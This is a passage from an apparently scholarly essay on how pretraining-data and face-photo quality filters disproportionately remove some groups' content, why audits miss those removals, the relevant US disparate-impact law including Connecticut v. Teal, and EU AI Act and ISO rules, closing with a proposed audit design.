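If Fricker is right, a group can be worse off even when no user receives a worse answer. The group can have a legitimate complaint even if nobody has a right to appear in a company's training data. Similarly, an employer need not hire any particular applicant but can still wrong one by rejecting them out of prejudice.

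### Alternatives to deletion

A traveller whose photograph is rejected can take another, but the author of a deleted page usually never learns of the deletion, so any alternative has to come from the developer. The developer may object that an alternative costs more or depends on labels that are worse than the filter. How to answer those objections depends on what researchers have tested.

A developer can tag each text with a toxicity score and later ask the model for text with a low score. Li and colleagues tried a numerical tag and a verbal one. Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts fell from 41 to 22 with the numerical tag and to 19 with the verbal tag, about as far as when they strongly steered a model trained on C4 alone. On a second set of prompts, it fell only from 31 to 28 and 30, respectively, and the models predicted ordinary text slightly less well. Tagging keeps AAL in the corpus, but Perspective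 would mark too much of it as toxic, so a model that avoids text tagged as toxic would probably avoid the dialect as well.

Rathi and Radford found that removing single tokens from training data could suppress a model's medical ability as much as removing whole documents, with less damage to its ability in biology. A developer could likewise mask a slur and keep the rest of the page. This would preserve the surrounding dialect, but the model would learn less about how people use the slur.

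OpenAI used reweighting to restore almost all of the balance that its image filter had upset, but there appears to be no comparable test for a dialect in text.

**Separate thresholds.** Results from Longpre and colleagues indirectly support setting thresholds by domain. At every threshold they tested, their quality filter improved answers to biomedical questions and worsened answers to questions about books. In theory, thresholds could also be set by dialect. If one group's scores are 0.3 standard deviations lower, lowering its threshold by the same amount equalises the retention rates. In practice, the AAL classifier would mistake many lists of names and search terms for AAL, so they would get the lower threshold. A program can probably tell a health site from a shop more reliably than it can identify a dialect.

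Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised some of them to a passing score for educational value. If a model rewrites a page from African American Language into standard English, the corpus keeps the facts but loses the dialect. This could reduce harm from how a model trained on the corpus depicts a group, but not harm from how poorly it understands the group's language.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared filtering out discouraging text about AI systems with adding positive synthetic text. Once the researchers had added the positive text, filtering brought only marginal further gains, which shrank after later training. The experiment did not concern people, but it shows that adding text can sometimes replace filtering. Image models similarly recognised more of the world's landmarks when researchers included captions in every language.

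For AAL, a developer could pay speakers for writing they agree to share. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, raising the share of AAL from 0.07% to 0.11% would take about 400 million tokens, or roughly 300 million words, the length of a few thousand novels. This would replace about as much text as the blocklist removed from C4, with better provenance and no spam. No one has tested whether it would improve answers for AAL speakers.

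Developers can also adjust a finished model. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, steering raised the share of AAL continuations after AAL openings by 18 to 24 percentage points, and scores on two general tests changed by at most 2.5 points. Steering is the best-tested remedy for the dialect gap itself. Developers can use it without knowing whether filters caused the gap, but it does not supply knowledge the model never acquired.

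### Three cases

A blocklist that contains a reclaimed slur probably removes more hip hop lyrics than country lyrics, although nobody seems to have compared the two. The developer's purpose explains this gap if the aim is a model that never prints the word, but if the aim is to remove hatred, removing a friendly use of the word is a mistake.

The third premise is the weakest. Lyrics are a poor guide to how people talk, speakers of AAL judged many texts with AAL features unsuitable for a model to imitate, and songwriters may not want companies to use their work. But a model trained without such lyrics might misread a user who quotes them. Masking the slur would meet most developers' needs, as long as they have permission to use the song. The argument against removal is therefore moderately strong for licensed lyrics and weak for unlicensed ones.

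**A page on gay health.** Suppose a clinic publishes a page on preventing HIV, and a blocklist deletes it because it contains the word "sex". Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation. Some of those pages were harmless. A rule against pornography gives no reason to delete medical advice. Losing one clinic's page would hardly matter, but the medical filtering experiment makes harm plausible if many such pages disappear. A developer could easily exempt known health sites. The argument against removal is strongest in this case, and only the size of the harm is in doubt.

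The answer changes if the page is a forum post in which a named man discusses his own infection. He may have good reason to want the post kept out of a training corpus, and exempting the whole forum would override his interest. A developer could keep the clinic's page and remove the post to protect his privacy, whatever either page says about sex.

**Product listings removed mostly from one region.** Many of the East Asian websites that Lucy and colleagues studied were about equipment and production, a topic that most filters score low. The first premise holds, but the second may not, because a rule against bare lists of specifications would remove such pages from any country. A manufacturer is also not obviously harmed when its catalogue is left out of a language model's training data, and users may prefer a model trained on fewer adverts.

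Language identification may be removing usable English along with the catalogues, since topic and length did not fully explain Asian websites' low English scores. A developer could check by comparing similar listings of the same length from different regions and reading the rejected ones. Any gap that remained between regions would be harder to excuse.

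## Why audits miss what filters remove

An auditor usually gives test items to the finished AI system and compares how many mistakes it makes for each group. An item that a filter discarded earlier never reaches the system, so the system can't make a mistake on it.

### A gate and a matcher

Suppose an airport has a quality gate that rejects unusable photographs and a matcher that compares the rest with passports. The gate rejects 2% of group A and 12% of group B. The matcher fails to recognise 1% of the people who reach it in each group, so an audit of the matcher would show no gap between the groups.

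Out of 10,000 genuine travellers in group A, the gate stops 200 and the matcher fails 98 of the other 9,800. That makes 298 failures, or 3.0%. Out of 10,000 in group B, the gate stops 1,200 and the matcher fails 88 of the other 8,800. That makes 1,288 failures, or 12.9%, which is more than four times group A's rate.

Biometric testers have a separate term for each way of counting. Under ISO/IEC 19795-1 (2021), the general standard for such tests, which the Bureau of Indian Standards hosts online, a photograph that the gate rejects doesn't count towards the false non-match rate (FNMR) but does count towards the false reject rate (FRR). If each person gets one attempt,

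FRR = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR),

where FTAR is the failure-to-acquire rate, the share of attempts that yield no usable sample. For group B this is 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.88, or 0.1288. A vendor that reports only the false non-match rate is following the standard's definition, but the reader learns nothing about the gate.

People who fail to enrol are excluded even earlier. The standard leaves their attempts out of the acquisition and matching figures, but offers a "generalized" false reject rate that includes them. If 1% of group A and 5% of group B had failed to enrol, the totals would rise to 4.0% and 17.2%.

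A stricter gate can therefore improve a matcher's published results. According to the standard, stricter quality requirements at enrolment raise the failure-to-enrol rate and improve matching. The gate also makes the system look slightly more secure for group B, because an impostor whose photograph fails at the gate cannot be falsely matched.

Bias research has often focused on the matcher. The survey *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020) defines unequal outcomes as differences in false matches and false non-matches. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests whether chatbot-style models can compare faces, mainly uses measures based on false matches. Both choices suit a study of matchers, but a benchmark built from stored photographs can't record failed captures because it contains only successful ones.

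A gap can also move from the matcher's error figures to the filter's rejection figures. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) cites a study in which African American participants had more false non-matches than White participants. Poor capture of darker skin explained the difference better than race did, and the effect varied by camera. An operator could remove such a gap from the matcher's figures by installing a strict quality filter that rejects the same photographs before matching, but the travellers would be no better off.

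### How filtering drops out of view

The gate problem also arises with text, because developers often set aside part of the cleaned corpus as a test set, so the test set has passed through the same filters as the training data. Suppose a filter keeps 40% of the pages in a dialect, mostly those closest to standard English, and the model misreads 12% of the dialect pages that passed and 40% of those that didn't. The error rate on the dialect pages in the test set would be 12%, but the rate on all the dialect pages would be 28.8% (0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 40%).

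Auditors may be unable to examine discarded pages because nobody kept them. Many pipelines save only their output and a count of removals, and auditors can't tell from a log entry of "3 million pages, low quality" whose pages were removed. If a developer names the Common Crawl snapshots it used and publishes its filtering code, anyone can rerun the filters and recover the discarded text. Open data of this kind made the studies of C4 and of websites' "about" pages possible. But if a kiosk deletes the photographs it rejects, auditors can't rerun its filter on them.

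Even when removed items are kept, the records rarely show who made each one, and software that guesses the dialect of a page is often wrong. Employment records are better, but they are shrinking. Since 1966, large US companies have had to report their workers' race and sex every year to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination. On December 8, 2026, the commission voted 2-1 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports covered only employees, so they did not directly show whom a screening tool had rejected, but the commission used them to look for signs of discrimination.

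Responsibility is also split between organisations. The developers of *OPEN-1B*, for example, started from two corpora that others had already filtered, so an audit of their own filtering would miss everything the earlier filters had removed. The same happens with photographs of faces. *Approaches to Facial Image Quality* (Halfen, Rajaraman and Wayman, 2021) describes a US Homeland Security office that compares photographs for other agencies. The office generally can't discard images and plans to give the better ones more weight instead. An audit of that office would find almost no exclusion, however many photographs the other agencies had rejected at the camera.

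Developers also call much of this filtering "cleaning" or "preprocessing", so a reviewer looking for unfair decisions is unlikely to start with a rule about short lines. Yet in FineWeb's tests, changing the limit in one such rule tripled the amount of text it removed.

Finally, even a reviewer who checks every filter may approve each one and miss their combined effect. US employment guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' pass rates as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose each of five filters keeps 95% of the group A pages that reach it and 90% of the group B pages. Each filter's ratio is about 0.95, well above 0.8. After all five, 77% of A's pages and 59% of B's remain, and the ratio is 0.76, which is below the threshold.

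### Connecticut v. Teal

Checking only the total can also mislead. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a written exam that a state agency gave in 1978 to employees who wanted permanent jobs as supervisors. Anyone who failed could not be considered for the jobs. The following table gives the numbers the Court reported, along with ratios and a middle row calculated from them.

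| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who sat the exam | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

In 1979, four Black employees sued after failing. More than a year later, about a month before trial, the agency made its promotions, using what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme. The agency then argued that the final result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence.

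The Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four. The law in question, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids employers to classify people in ways that deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race or sex, among other grounds. Someone who fails an unfair test has lost an opportunity, and promoting another person of the same race doesn't restore it. The Court did not rule the exam unlawful, and the agency could still defend it by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

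Justice Powell dissented. He thought that since the employees had used group figures to show discrimination, the employer should be allowed to answer with group figures, which showed that the process as a whole had favoured Black candidates.

#### From applicants to documents

The majority's reasoning, as a moral argument, fits a face-photo gate almost perfectly. A woman whose photograph the gate rejects gains nothing when it accepts a photograph of someone else from her group. The reasoning fits a program that screens job applications even better, since Title VII itself covers such screening.

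A pretraining corpus is different because the filter judges documents. People whose pages are discarded usually haven't applied for anything and may be glad to be left out. The loss to users depends on everything the model eventually learns from. If a developer removes much of a dialect's text at one step and later adds as much comparable writing, users may lose nothing, and Powell's view seems better.

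But much depends on the word "comparable". The majority cited a 1971 case in which an employer refused to hire women with preschool children. The Court found that the rule could break the law even though women made up 75 to 80% of the people in the job. Similarly, a developer could restore the share of African American Language (AAL) in a corpus by adding song lyrics and still have almost no AAL about health or work. An auditor should therefore judge documents by the total, but calculate it separately for different kinds of text. The auditor still needs the rates at each step to find out which filter to change.

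### Where US disparate-impact law stands

*Teal* is a disparate impact case. Under this branch of law, a practice that harms one group more than others can be illegal even if nobody intended that effect. A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

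The statute still contains this test, but the federal government has been abandoning it. The EEOC had stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program expects other agencies to follow, because the department also reviews their rules.

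*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, goes further and concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It mainly argues that employers who fear liability for statistical gaps will start making decisions by race. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which could either keep the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better and risk a lawsuit, or throw the results out because of race.

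The opinion keeps the three steps but makes them much harder for workers. An employer would need only a rational business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job-related. Any alternative would have to work just as well, including on cost. Almost every quality filter would meet this standard.

The requirement to identify a particular practice is hardest to meet when a filter is hidden. An applicant who never hears back can't easily tell whether a keyword rule, a scoring model or a recruiter turned them down. Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if the applicant can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis, but showing this also takes some knowledge of the process.

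The opinion guides federal agencies and does not bind the courts. A law firm update, Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), reports that former agency leaders consider it a risk to employers. In July 2026 the National Law Review pointed out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate-impact rules. In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, which contain the 0.8 ratio, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

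Counting rejections by group would remain useful in court even if disparate impact claims were abolished. The National Law Review noted in August 2026 that under new rules from several federal agencies, statistical gaps can still be used as evidence of intentional discrimination. These laws do not protect a person whose web page is filtered out, because that person is not applying for a job.

### What four sets of rules require

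| Rule | Does it cover the removed set? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Indirectly, through duties to manage data preparation and look for bias and gaps | August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems in the Act as adopted; the Commission later proposed a delay |
| EU public summary of training content | No, apart from a general account of how the developer removes illegal content | Since August 2, 2025 for new general-purpose models; from August 2, 2027 for older ones |
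| New York City's hiring-tool audits | Yes, for applicants the audited tool turns down; no, for training data and earlier screening | Since July 2023, with an audit no more than a year old |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Yes, for people who fail to enrol or give a usable sample | When a tester, buyer or regulator adopts it; published in October 2024 |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants. Their developers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify data gaps that could prevent compliance with the Act. They must also manage data-preparation steps, including "cleaning". They could hardly do this well without looking at what the cleaning removed, but the article doesn't require them to keep the removed data or publish rejection rates. In November 2025 the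 European Commission proposed postponing the duties for systems such as hiring tools to December 2027 at the latest, so the date they take effect depends on that amendment. The Act's high-risk category for biometrics also excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as many passport gates do.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. They follow an official template and list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. A reader could learn that a developer scraped a certain newspaper but not that a filter then dropped half of the articles. The Act also requires technical documentation of how developers curated their data, for example by filtering it. Developers give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and the public doesn't see it. Developers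 of most open-source models don't have to prepare it.

New York City's law comes closest to the approach in *Teal*. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's selection rate for each sex and racial group and divide it by the rate for the most selected group. They must also publish a summary of the results. The audit counts rejected applicants because each group's selection rate includes them in its denominator. But if a simple rule about postcodes or gaps in employment removes people before they reach the tool, the tool's audit can still show no disparity between groups, like the audit of the airport's matcher.

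The biometric standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, is the only one of the four that deals directly with the filter. According to ISO's (2024) description of its scope, "performance" includes failure to enrol, failure to acquire and the time a person needs, as well as matching errors. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to set limits on gaps between groups, and it gives no guidance on finding the causes of those gaps. It also lacks a dedicated method for comparing quality scores between groups, so Dörsch and colleagues proposed one. ISO registered a revision in January 2025, according to a notice from its Serbian member body.

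### What developers disclose

Since these rules make so little public, outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. The most useful accounts come from developers with open or partly open models. *Olmo 3* gives the number of documents left after each main step. Among the reports from 2026, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes how many useful pages its filters had wrongly discarded, and *Apertus 1.5* estimates how much data would be lost under two interpretations of site owners' wishes. These figures don't distinguish between dialects or social groups, but they show that a developer can count what its filters remove and publish the result.

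The companies with the strongest models tend to publish much less about their filters. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 covers data filtering in a few sentences. It mentions filtering for quality, personal information and harmful content, including sexual content involving minors, but gives no thresholds or removal rates. If such a model handles a dialect badly, outsiders can't tell whether a filter contributed.

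### An audit that would work

The simplest improvement is to mark a random sample of items before any filter runs and track them through the whole pipeline. For a pool the size of *Olmo 3*'s, one page in 10,000 would be about 25 million pages. At 5 kilobytes of text each, they would take up roughly 126 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The developer should run every filter on every marked page, including pages that an earlier filter rejected. Whatever order the filters run in, the developer can then measure the rejection rate of each filter, the rejection rate of the whole pipeline, and the overlap between filters.

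People then need to read some of what the filters removed. Reading 400 randomly chosen pages from each of eight filters, at two minutes a page, would take about 107 hours. If readers judged that a filter had wrongly removed about 20% of its 400 pages, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Paying for this reading would cost little compared with training a large model. The pages they judge can also serve as a test set that no filter has cleaned.

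Reading pages at random turns up too few in a rare dialect such as AAL, so the auditor also needs matched texts. Speakers of the dialect write each passage in both AAL and standard English, and the auditor checks which versions pass at the developer's actual threshold. If 60 of 1,000 pairs pass only in standard English and 20 pass only in AAL, the pass rate for AAL is four percentage points lower, give or take about two. The auditor still needs the marked sample to measure how much real writing the filter removes.

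An auditor of a face-photo check should count everyone who starts it, including those who give up. Volunteers can state their own group, and the auditor can report retries and waiting times alongside final failures. For both text and face filters, the auditor should publish the threshold and the actual rates at each step and in total.

#### Privacy and group labels

The removed set is awkward to keep because it contains what the developer was trying to get rid of. Some of it will be home addresses, and an image pipeline may catch child sexual abuse material, which a developer can't simply store for research, so the developer should keep only a count of it. For the rest, a small encrypted sample with a deletion date carries much less risk than an archive of everything. A kiosk operator can store the score, the reason for rejection and the volunteer's stated group, and delete the photograph.

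Labelling people creates a different danger, since a list of authors by race or sexuality could do more harm than the filter. For text, the auditor can usually label the writing rather than the writer. For faces, the biometric standard advises against inferring a person's group from the sample under test, because a distorting lens could change both the guessed group and the matching result and create a false link between them. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

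An audit can go ahead despite missing labels. In *Teal*, 15 candidates had not stated their race, and nine of them passed. If all nine were Black and the six who failed were White, the most favourable case for the employer, the ratio of pass rates would rise from 0.68 to 0.79, still below 0.8. An auditor can make the same calculation for any filter and report the range.

#### Spammers and outside access

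Publishing a filter helps people who want to get past it. A spammer with a copy of a quality classifier could rewrite an advert until it passes, and the experiment with Wikipedia-style rewriting suggests that a change of style alone can get some pages accepted. The risk is greatest for a filter that is still in use and that people are trying to beat, such as a guardrail. It is lower for a rule about word counts, and lower still for a filter whose crawl is already finished, because nobody can change an old snapshot. Rejection rates by group are of almost no use to a spammer, so the risk is no reason to withhold them.

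Where code has to stay secret, an outside auditor can run it on the developer's computers. The auditor should choose the random sample and the matched texts, because a developer could choose pages it knows will pass. The auditor also needs the right to publish the rates without the developer's approval. A small company may not be able to afford an audit, but many small companies build on the same few filtered corpora, so one good audit of FineWeb-Edu or DCLM's corpus would serve every model trained on it. The developers who still have the code and the list of snapshots are best placed to carry it out.
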